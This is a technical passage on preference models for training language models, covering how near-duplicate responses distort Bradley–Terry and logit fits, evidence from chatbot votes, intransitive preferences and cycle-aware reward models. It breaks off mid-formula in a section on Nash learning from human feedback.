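Xu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of raters like two equivalent responses, Y1 and Y2, and pick between them at random, while the other 40% like only Y3. Shown all three, raters choose them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. A multinomial logit that reproduces these shares scores Y3 higher than each of the others by $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29. If raters compared only Y1 and Y3, 60% would choose Y1, and Bradley–Terry would score Y1 higher by $\ln(3/2)$, or 0.41.

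If the penalty is $\beta = 0.1$ and the base model gives all three responses the same probability, the optimal policy would produce Y3 90% of the time after training on choices among all three, but less than 1% of the time after training on pairs.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting choices from larger sets into pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. Whether the conversion helps depends on what the raters reported. The table shows each method's results for the same raters, assuming they order equivalent responses at random.

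| Raters' answers | Model fitted | Odds of Y1 against Y3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 2 |
| Best of three | Multinomial logit | 3 to 4 |
| Best of three, split into winner–loser pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 4 |
| Full ranking | Plackett–Luce | 2 to 1 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | Bradley–Terry | 3 to 2 |

Splitting a best choice into pairs doesn't help, because a rater who picks Y2 also prefers Y1 to Y3 but can't report it. A full ranking includes that comparison, so both fits to full rankings favour the majority, although Plackett–Luce exaggerates how much.

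In practice, the sets usually come from the policy itself. Suppose it produces the majority's kind of response with probability $\zeta$, and raters see sets of $K$ samples. Xu and colleagues prove that, when each kind has a single score and there is enough data, the fit favours the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of raters is below

$$F(\zeta) = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

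$F$ is the average share of places that the majority's preferred kind of response takes up in sets containing both kinds. Under a multinomial logit with equal scores, each kind wins in proportion to the places it fills, so a kind that wins less often than that gets a lower score. For pairs, $F$ is always one half, so the majority's kind gets the higher score. For sets of four with $\zeta = 0.8$, $F$ is 66%, so the kind preferred by a 60% majority gets the lower score. A policy that already gives most people what they want is therefore more likely to be trained to stop doing so. DPO fails under the same condition.

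They also showed the failure in a trained reward model, using systems current in 2023. The experiment used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", with answers from GPT-3.5, which were usually brief, and GPT-4, which were usually more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters. Its instructions asked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time regardless of how many answers it saw.

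The team trained reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using 800 queries for each format. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, which is about the best it could do with raters who split 70–30. When each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

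The result matches the theory. Three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single GPT-3.5 answer. That implies a score gap of $\ln(9/7)$, or 0.25, in favour of GPT-3.5. But the researchers chose both the raters' tastes and the lopsided sets, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training data.

### Near-duplicates in pairwise data

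Pairwise comparisons solve the problem with Y1, Y2 and Y3 because there are only two kinds of response. With three kinds, near-duplicates can distort a pairwise fit too, because they change the Borda scores that determine how it ranks the responses.

Suppose 70% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 30% rank them B, C, A. Raters compare every pair equally often. Then someone adds a paraphrase of C, which raters can't tell from the original.

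| Response | Average win rate, three responses | Average win rate with the paraphrase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 70% |
| B | 65% | 77% |
| C | 15% | 27% |

B always beats C, so adding a paraphrase of C raises B's score relative to A's. In the Bradley–Terry fit, A goes from 0.16 ahead of B to 0.27 behind, even though the paraphrase contains no new information about A or B. With $\beta = 0.1$ and equal base probabilities, the optimal policy favours A by about 5 to 1 without the paraphrase and B by about 14 to 1 with it.

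Some training methods give wrong results from pairwise comparisons even when there are only two kinds of response. Inclusive learning, for instance, uses the policy's own log-probability of a response as its score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an idea that has 10 equivalent wordings and 40% prefer one that has 100. The fit makes each wording of the majority's idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the ideas' total probabilities are in the ratio 15 to 100 and the policy expresses the majority's idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers because they have more possible wordings. DPO avoids this particular problem because it scores each response relative to the base model.

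In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) call a method *robust to approximate clones* if adding a response close enough to an existing one gives the two almost the same reward and barely changes any other reward. They prove that Bradley–Terry with the usual penalty on large scores lacks this property, even when the data contain the true preference rate for every pair.

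Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. Each response $y$ gets a weight $w(y)$, the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big),$$

plus a weighted penalty on large scores. If A, B and C start with equal weights, C and its paraphrase divide C's weight between them, and A stays ahead.

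Suppose responses are points in a unit square and the data contain three of its corners, with weights of 0.375 for (0, 0), 0.25 for (1, 0) and 0.375 for (1, 1). Adding a near-duplicate of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight of (1, 1) to 0.025 and gives the duplicate 0.395. The other two weights change only slightly, to 0.34 for (0, 0) and 0.24 for (1, 0). If raters treat similar responses similarly, the loss also hardly changes, which is the main idea of the proof that the method is robust.

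Procaccia and colleagues tested this on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated three kinds of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average reward at first, but art did after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted loss, the averages stayed about the same. The researchers point out that this shows near-duplicates can distort the scores, but not how often they do. Ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not fall into such distinct groups.

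The developer must also choose a distance for the method, and Halpern and colleagues stress that its guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, metric and space of possible responses. In the opening example about South Africa, response A is "Jacob Zuma." and response C is "Cyril Ramaphosa." A distance based mainly on form could treat them as near-duplicates, though one is right and the other wrong. It might also place C far from B, which gives the same name with a long caveat. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as similar, instead of finding and deleting duplicates. Exact copies don't affect Nash learning from human feedback, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can still change the policy it produces, however close they are.

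### Nested logit

Another approach is to change the choice model. The nested logit, which McFadden helped to develop in the 1970s, sorts options into groups called nests. For a response $i$ in nest $B$, the probability of being chosen is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{e^{u_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda}} \times \frac{\big(\sum_{j \in B} e^{u_j/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}}{\sum_{B'} \big(\sum_{j \in B'} e^{u_j/\lambda}\big)^{\lambda}}.$$

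The first factor is the probability of choosing $i$ given that the choice is from nest $B$, and the second is the probability of choosing from nest $B$. The parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how different the members of a nest are. At $\lambda = 1$ the formula reduces to the multinomial logit.

If "cat" and "feline" share a nest and all utilities are equal, "dog" gets $1/(1+2^\lambda)$ of the choices. This share is 33% when $\lambda = 1$ and 41% when $\lambda = 0.5$, and it approaches the correct 50% as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The model can also reproduce both the 30–30–40 split among Y1, Y2 and Y3 and the 60–40 split between Y1 and Y3.

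Nesting also affects pairwise comparisons. When both responses come from one nest, the log-odds are $(u_i-u_j)/\lambda$, so votes between them are more lopsided than their scores would otherwise imply. The reason is clearest with normal noise. If a rater's impressions of two similar responses share most of their noise, the shared part cancels when the rater compares them, and a small difference in quality decides the vote. With a noise variance of $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$,

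$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{u_i-u_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

### Votes between related chatbots

Researchers can use Chatbot Arena votes to test whether log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, as Bradley–Terry requires, and whether they fail to do so for similar chatbots in particular. They can't use the votes to test Luce's axiom directly, because Chatbot Arena shows only two responses at a time.

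Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ran this test on 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from April 2023 to August 2024. They labelled pairs of chatbots as versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other products of one lab, or unrelated. They then fitted

$$\log\frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j),$$

where $s_i$ is a chatbot's score and $k_{ij}$ depends only on the relation between the two chatbots. It is 1 for unrelated pairs. A value of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% preference into 76%.

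| Relation | Votes to August 2024 | Votes from April to July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other products of one lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 votes with a winner, but their results against the same opponents imply only 60.3%. If noise is uncorrelated between unrelated chatbots, 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 0.47 between versions.

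The 2024 evidence is fairly strong. The three multipliers stayed above 1 when the researchers restricted the votes to English prompts, removed repeated prompts, gave each chatbot a separate score every week, or dropped the weeks after a launch. Unrelated chatbots launched within two weeks of each other showed no effect, with a multiplier of 0.99. The size of the effect depends on how one treats ties, which are more common between related chatbots. Under Davidson's tie model, the multiplier for versions falls from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two barely change. The 2025 data have far fewer votes, and no single multiplier is clearly above 1, although together they reject Bradley–Terry.

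Surface similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in meaning. In the 2025 votes, the family labels added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for how similar two chatbots' answers were in wording. In a set of votes from summer 2024, formatting was the best predictor and the labels still helped. One explanation is that raters compare near-copies on the few details where they differ. Another is that raters disagree about traits a whole family shares, such as its tone, and these disagreements cancel when both chatbots come from that family. Bakshi and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

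The researchers also built a correction that lets both the multiplier and the chance of a tie depend on similarity in wording, length and formatting. An alternative version uses the family labels, which makes it a nested logit on pairs. The family version improved predictions of held-out 2024 votes by only about 0.1%, almost entirely by predicting ties better, but its multipliers made the odds between models in the same family more accurate. Uncorrected scores put those odds about 9% too close to even on the log scale, and the correction roughly halved that error. When the researchers applied a correction learned from the 2024 votes to the 2025 votes without refitting it, they could not establish any gain in predicting winners.

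The leaderboard hardly changes, since about 89% of the votes are between unrelated chatbots. On the 2024 votes, the family version moved scores by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, and no chatbot moved more than three places. On the 2025 votes, the similarity version moved some scores by up to 21 Elo points, mostly those of chatbots whose answers are unlike the others'. A 21-point gain raises a chatbot's chance of winning an even match from 50% to 53%.

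A developer therefore shouldn't rely on a leaderboard to tell whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

It is less clear whether this carries over to reward models, which score individual responses to the same prompt. The two responses in a training pair often come from the same policy, so they could be near-duplicates. Bakshi and colleagues looked at 177,467 human comparisons of summaries published in 2020 and estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for two samples from one policy. But the estimate was only 1.02 in the training part of the data, and across all pairs of machine-written summaries, votes were less decisive when the summaries were more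 similar. They call the result inconclusive.

### Adding a twin to the menu

To test the axiom itself, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 nano) judge sets of two and three answers. Eight other models, including four pairs of closely related ones, had written the answers to 200 Arena prompts. The researchers varied the order of the answers to balance out the judges' position biases, and collected 138,400 judgements.

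The test compares the odds of choosing an outsider T over an answer S1 in two menus that differ only in the third answer. In one menu, that answer comes from a model related to the one that wrote S1, and in the other from an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the odds are the same in both menus. If the related model's answer takes its votes mostly from S1, the odds of T over S1 are higher in the menu that includes it.

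Pooled over prompts, the log-odds of T rose by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), and the estimate was positive for all four judges. The shift is small, enough to turn a 50–50 split into about 52.5% to 47.5%.

Part of this effect may come from pooling different kinds of prompt. Suppose S1 and its relative both have a worth of 4 on coding prompts and 1/4 on poetry prompts, while T and the unrelated answer always have a worth of 1. Luce's axiom then holds exactly on every prompt. But over equal numbers of coding and poetry prompts, T is chosen 39% of the time and S1 31% when the third option is the relative, and these shares are reversed when it is the unrelated answer. In the experiment, related models did tend to do well on the same prompts.

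When the researchers compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was still clearly positive for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each. The estimates for the other two judges were slightly negative, but neither was distinguishable from zero. This weaker result is more relevant to training, because a reward model compares responses to the same prompt.

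For three of the four judges, a nested logit fitted to pairs predicted choices among three answers worse than a model without nests. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the best $\lambda$ for two sizes of one model was 1.21 on sets of three, above the limit of 1, because the larger size took votes from the unrelated model instead of from the smaller size. Developers therefore can't learn from pairs alone how near-duplicates affect larger sets.

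The PRISM data, in which 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, provide some human evidence too. If we count the top-rated answer as the choice, the twin effect is clear for only one pair of related models, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, with a log-odds shift of 0.40 (interval 0.08 to 0.69).

Those tests use related chatbots, whose answers can still differ a lot. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju tested paraphrases, though of category labels instead of responses. Their test system, Jev, receives a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. In cases where the probability was split mainly between the correct label and a wrong one, the correct label averaged 65.6%. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong label lowered this only to 64.0%, whereas Luce's axiom predicts about 49%. Almost all of the paraphrase's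 probability came from the original wrong label, but the paraphrase got only about a third of their combined probability instead of half.

A second system, which scores every label separately, behaved almost as the axiom predicts, and the correct label lost probability to the paraphrase. Reward models also score each response separately, so the same error will occur whenever a developer turns their scores into choice probabilities for a set that contains near-duplicates.

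### Attraction and compromise

Similar options usually take votes from each other, but sometimes a new option helps an existing one. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two such effects from consumer research. In the *attraction effect*, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one option but not clearly worse than the other leads people to choose the first option more often. In the *compromise effect*, an existing option gains votes because a new option makes it look like the middle choice.

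Adding a copy of response B with a spelling mistake might make B look better against C, and adding a very long answer might make a moderately long one look reasonable. Nested logit can't represent these gains, because in any random utility model whose utilities don't depend on the choice set, a new option can only reduce the others' shares of the vote or leave them unchanged.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a model that lets utilities depend on the set. The utility of response $j$ in set $S$ is

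$$u_j(S) = v_j(\varnothing) + \sum_{k} v_j(\{k\}) + \sum_{k,l} v_j(\{k,l\}) + \dots,$$

where the sums run over the other responses in the set, and the choice probabilities are proportional to $e^{u_j(S)}$. The first term is the utility of $j$ regardless of context. A decoy $k$ that helps $j$ has a positive $v_j(\{k\})$, while a similar response that takes its votes has a negative one. A compromise needs two extremes, so it appears as a positive $v_j(\{k,l\})$.

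The number of terms grows exponentially with the size of the set, so DeepHalo computes them with a neural network. Each layer averages information about all the options into a summary and uses it to adjust every option's representation. In the basic design, each added layer lets interactions involve one more option, so the developer can limit how complex the effects are by choosing the number of layers.

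DeepHalo predicted held-out choices better than the multinomial logit in all five datasets of travel and hotel choices. Some of this advantage comes from flexibility unrelated to context effects, since an ordinary neural network without them also beat the multinomial logit in the two datasets with detailed features. For shopping trips in San Francisco, a version limited to the effects of single options and pairs of options fitted almost as well as one that allowed every interaction.

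Zhang and colleagues mention language-model training as a possible application but don't test it. A deployed chatbot usually shows one response, so a reward taken from such a model should not depend on other responses that the user never sees. Choices alone don't determine the context-free term $v_j(\varnothing)$, which seems the natural candidate for this reward. The developer has to add constraints, and different constraints can give different rewards.

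The evidence for attraction and compromise in AI judges comes from choices other than judging AI text. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports attraction effects when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose among job candidates, and a strong compromise effect for GPT-4. The results depended on the decoy's qualifications. For example, GPT-4 showed no attraction effect in the initial test with mechanical engineers, but it did with other decoys. Jev showed the opposite of attraction, since a label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer. The experiments with Arena prompts and PRISM tested only whether similar answers take votes from each other, so they don't show whether attraction and compromise affect judgements of AI text.

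Checking for every possible violation is not practical. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of judgements a reliable test needs grows at least with the square root of the combined size of all the sets it covers. Going from 20 responses to 40 multiplies that minimum by about 1,400 if the test covers every possible set, but only doubles it if the test covers just pairs. Even a single check can take thousands of votes. With three equally popular responses, it takes about 4,800 votes on each menu to put a log-odds shift of 0.10, the size that the four judges showed, two standard errors from zero. A developer who collects choices from sets of four would do best to test the violation most likely to affect those sets, by replacing one response with a paraphrase of another and seeing which response loses votes.

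## When preferences go in circles

Even when each rater is consistent, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the earlier example with three different rankings. No scores can reproduce those majorities, because A would have to score higher than itself.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a rater prefers response $i$ to response $j$. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that, for any three responses,

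$$p_{ij} \ge \tfrac12 \ \text{ and } \ p_{jk} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{ik} \ge \tfrac12.$$

This rules out majority cycles but puts no other limit on the size of the majorities. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires $p_{ik} \ge \max(p_{ij}, p_{jk})$ under the same conditions, and a moderate version replaces the maximum with the minimum. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, the conditions allow these preferences for A over C:

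| Condition | Preference for A over C |
| --- | --- |
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | at least 70% |
| Strong transitivity | at least 90% |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 95.5% |

Bradley–Terry implies the strong version, and therefore the other two. If $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half, then $u_i \ge u_j \ge u_k$. The score gap from $i$ to $k$ is the sum of the gaps from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $k$, so it is at least as large as either. Because the link function is increasing, $p_{ik}$ is at least as large as both $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$.

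The same proof works for Thurstone's model and for any other model with one score per response and an increasing link function. It does not cover every random utility model, because a model whose noise represents fixed differences between raters can produce a cycle, as in the example with three rankings.

Transitive majorities don't guarantee that Bradley–Terry fits. In the earlier example, raters preferred A to B 55% of the time, B to C 90% and A to C 60%, so their preferences were moderately but not strongly transitive. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can represent the direction of every majority if and only if the majorities are transitive. For Bradley–Terry to fit, the rewards must also reproduce the percentages, which is a much stricter requirement.

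### Two sources of cycles

One rater can produce a cycle without making a mistake. Take three responses with these places on three attributes:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A rater who prefers whichever response is better on two of the three attributes will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to a 1954 paper by Kenneth May. More generally, Raheja and Pochhi say that cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons.

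The other kind of cycle, known as the Condorcet paradox, arises when three equally large groups of raters take the place of the three attributes. Each group has a consistent ranking, but two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that a cycle leads to equal rewards. Here each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so all three have a Borda score of one half. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted scores are equal and every predicted preference is 1/2, just as if raters had tossed a coin every time.

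Even a small, ordinary group of raters can produce a cycle. If three raters each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time. As the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle somewhere among them approaches 1, even with three raters. But real raters agree on a great deal, so these probabilities don't measure how common cycles are in practice.

### Cycles in votes on chatbots

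Most of the human evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, where the items are AI systems instead of single responses. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations with 20 chatbots and found a cycle in which gpt4all-13b-snoozy beat RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which beat chatglm-6b, which beat gpt4all-13b-snoozy. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives the same three chatbots as its example of a violation of weak transitivity. Both papers used the same public dataset, so the second is not independent evidence of the cycle. The cycle had no effect on first place, because one chatbot still beat all the others.

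Sampling noise could easily produce such a cycle. If three chatbots are equally good, each pair's observed majority is a coin toss, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Twenty equally good chatbots would produce about 285 cycles among their 1,140 trios. Real chatbots differ in strength, which makes chance cycles rarer. But the dataset has only about 170 conversations per pair on average, including ties, so an observed majority of 53% could well be the reverse of the true majority.

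Xing accounted for noise explicitly, using a different set of 57,477 Arena votes. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 remaining votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. The 32 scores have 31 free differences, so the 74 pairs form 43 independent loops, and Bradley–Terry implies that the log-odds around each loop sum to zero. Xing measured how far the sums were from zero, then simulated 2,000 datasets of the same size from a fitted Bradley–Terry model. The sums from the real votes were further from zero than noise could plausibly explain, and the test rejected Bradley–Terry at the 1% level.

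That is good evidence against a single scale but not evidence of a majority cycle. The earlier preferences of 55%, 90% and 60% would fail the same test with enough votes, even though they contain no cycle. Votes between related chatbots, which are more lopsided than their scores imply, could also contribute to the result.

A real cycle between chatbots can occur even without a cycle between responses. The three columns in the table above could be coding, poetry and mathematics prompts, with every rater agreeing on the order for each kind. Pooling the votes would then produce a cycle, even though one score per response would perfectly describe the preferences on each prompt. Xing notes that the votes pool many prompts and raters, so the result can't show where the cycle comes from.

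A rater's answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistencies in two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful. Systematic errors don't average out as random ones do, so more votes alone won't distinguish them from preferences.

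### Why reward-model data rarely allow a test

A cycle requires at least three responses to the same prompt and a comparison of every pair. Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle. Full rankings don't help detect cycles in a rater's preferences either, because the format forces each rater to be consistent.

Even comparing all three pairs among outputs A, B and C may not test whether a rater's preferences are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, points out that if B beats both A and C, the third comparison cannot complete a cycle. A rater who chooses at random produces cycles in a quarter of all trios on average, but in half of those where the first two results leave a cycle possible. Reported cycle rates are therefore hard to compare unless they include the same kinds of trios.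 Language models used as raters also produce cycles, as *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents, but these aren't evidence about people.

Collecting only one vote per pair can also misrepresent the majority preferences. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, the majority preferences are transitive and put A first. But if a different rater judges each pair, the three votes will form a cycle for 24% of prompts. B will win both of its comparisons for 40% of prompts, while A will win both of its comparisons for only 36%.

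This weakens an argument by Xiao and colleagues about why standard training works well in practice. They prove that if the data contain exactly one vote on every pair, Bradley–Terry gives the highest score to any response that wins all its comparisons. The proof is correct, but it concerns the response that wins the recorded votes, which in this example is more often B than the majority's favourite.

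### A test that assumes a cycle

Older tests usually take transitivity as the null hypothesis. When votes are few, they often fail to reject it even when there is a cycle. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) instead takes the failure of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting the null is positive evidence that the majorities are transitive.

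For three responses, the test looks at the observed shares preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These form a cycle if all three are above one half or all three are below it. The test measures how far the votes are from the nearest cycle. With $n$ comparisons of each pair, a share $x$ on the wrong side of one half adds

$$2n\big[x \log 2x + (1-x)\log 2(1-x)\big]$$

to the distance. The test adds up these amounts for each direction of the cycle and keeps the smaller total. With more than three responses, it uses the smallest distance for any trio. It rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the distance exceeds about 4.23.

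For example, suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C in 60 out of 100 comparisons each. The share preferring C to A is then 40%, and raising it to 50% would allow a cycle. This distance is 4.03, just short of the threshold. With the same percentages, reaching the threshold would take about 106 comparisons per pair, or 318 judgements for one prompt.

The threshold doesn't rise with the number of responses, because every trio has to pass and an extra trio can only make it harder to declare preferences transitive. In Toyoda's simulations with 3, 10 and 15 items and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, the test wrongly declared preferences transitive close to 5% of the time in the hardest case. An earlier test from 2021 made this error far more than 5% of the time in that case, because it assumes that no pair is evenly split. The older test was generally better at confirming transitivity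 when the preferred item in every pair won 55% of the time, but Toyoda's test reached high power with fewer comparisons when that figure was 65% and there were 15 items.

The method requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, so it can't be applied directly to Arena votes or ordinary reward-model data. Toyoda leaves uneven and sparse data to future work. The method also can't confirm transitivity for three equally good responses, because arbitrarily small changes to the even splits between them would create a cycle. Passing the test shows only that the weak condition holds, which is not enough to justify Bradley–Terry.

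### Treating cycles as errors

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) handle cycles by cleaning the data. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of open reward models, they collected 40 million comparisons and selected 26 million for training. They regard cycles as clusters of inconsistent labels that usually arise from near-ties, subjective tasks with several good answers, or conflicts between groups of raters.

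The developers first use language models to label each comparison by how objective and how controversial it is. They then train a reward model, find the human-checked comparisons that it gets wrong, and collect more labels on similar examples. Finally, they train a "gold" reward model only on human-checked data. They keep an existing label if it agrees with the gold model and with either the best current reward model or a group of language-model judges. Otherwise, they discard or reverse it.

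The best model trained on the selected data averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model it was compared with averaged 73.8% and was almost nine times as large. Adding discarded comparisons with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6%, so many of the original labels must have been wrong by the benchmarks' standards. About three quarters of the comparisons were objective, and a cycle among answers to a coding or arithmetic question is probably an error.

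The filter can't distinguish a real cycle from a labelling error. The gold model gives each response one score, so its scores must contradict at least one comparison in every cycle, whether or not the label is wrong. In the example with three equal groups, reversing any one of the majorities would overrule two thirds of the raters. Of the three causes that Liu and colleagues list, a conflict between groups isn't an error, and a subjective task with several good answers may not involve one.

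They acknowledge part of this, saying that some discarded comparisons are valid and that their strict guidelines may miss minority preferences. They report that reviewers agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, as evidence that it improves consistency. These figures measure agreement on individual comparisons, not how many cycles were real. The benchmarks can't settle that either, since most have one designated answer. It would be safer to correct labels on objective questions and keep conflicting labels on subjective ones.

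### Vectors instead of scores

A network trained to read two responses together and predict which one is preferred can represent cycles, because it can learn any pattern of preferences. But comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 evaluations, and the prediction can change when the two responses swap places.

The General Preference Model avoids both problems. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response $i$ has two coordinates, $(a_i, b_i)$, and the log-odds that raters prefer $i$ to $j$ are

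$$s(i,j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the responses reverses the formula's sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities add to 1. If every $b_i$ equals 1, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model.

To represent a cycle, the model can treat each response as an arrow from the origin. Response $i$ beats $j$ if the shortest turn from arrow $i$ to arrow $j$ is anticlockwise. Three responses whose arrows are 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle, and giving each arrow a length of about 0.89 reproduces the two-thirds majorities exactly. The vectors can also have more pairs of coordinates, with the prompt determining how much each pair counts. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any table of pairwise preferences. The network processes each response once, so comparing 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, followed by arithmetic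 that takes little compute.

The table compares this model with Bradley–Terry reward models. In the last two rows, a 2-billion-parameter preference model guided three rounds of policy training.

| Test | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four datasets of constructed cycles | 50.0–62.9% | 100% |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |
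| AlpacaEval win rate of the trained policy | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | 42.2% | 37.7% |

The first row shows that the model can learn cycles, while a single score can get at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right. But the researchers built these cycles from UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, so the result doesn't show that raters produce cycles. RewardBench tests each pair of responses separately, so representing cycles gives no direct advantage there. The improvement on RewardBench must come mostly from something else, perhaps the model's extra flexibility.

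In all 12 matched comparisons, policies trained with the new model had a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval, but they also wrote longer answers. Their length-adjusted win rate was lower in ten of the 12.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the vector model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. With two coordinates, no arrow can represent the fourth response, because it can beat only responses whose arrows lie on one side of it, and the other three point all the way around the circle. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number of them, there is a larger cycle for which the model cannot represent an overall winner.

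Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vector term:

$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^\top W v_j,$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. A response that beats everything gets a high $r$, and the vectors describe the cycles. On RewardBench 2, this improved on the older models by a modest 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it.

If the cycle comes from combining groups of raters with different preferences, another option is to give each group its own transitive scores. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies this idea to choices made by language models.

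### Choosing a policy when nothing wins

Even a perfect preference model does not determine which response the policy should give when preferences form a cycle, because every response in the cycle loses to another. One solution is to pick a response at random using a *maximal lottery*, a probability distribution over responses whose expected margin against any other distribution is at least zero. The margin of $y$ over $z$ is $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$, where $P(y \succ z)$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $z$. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always selects it. In a cycle of three responses with equal majorities, the lottery gives each a probability of one third.

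If the majorities are unequal, with 55% of raters preferring A to B, 60% preferring B to C, and 65% preferring C to A, the lottery selects A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would instead rank B and C joint first, because they tie for the highest Borda score.

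Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a lottery. As Zeng and colleagues describe, it has two stages, like standard training, but the first fits a preference model instead of a reward model. The second looks for the policy

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

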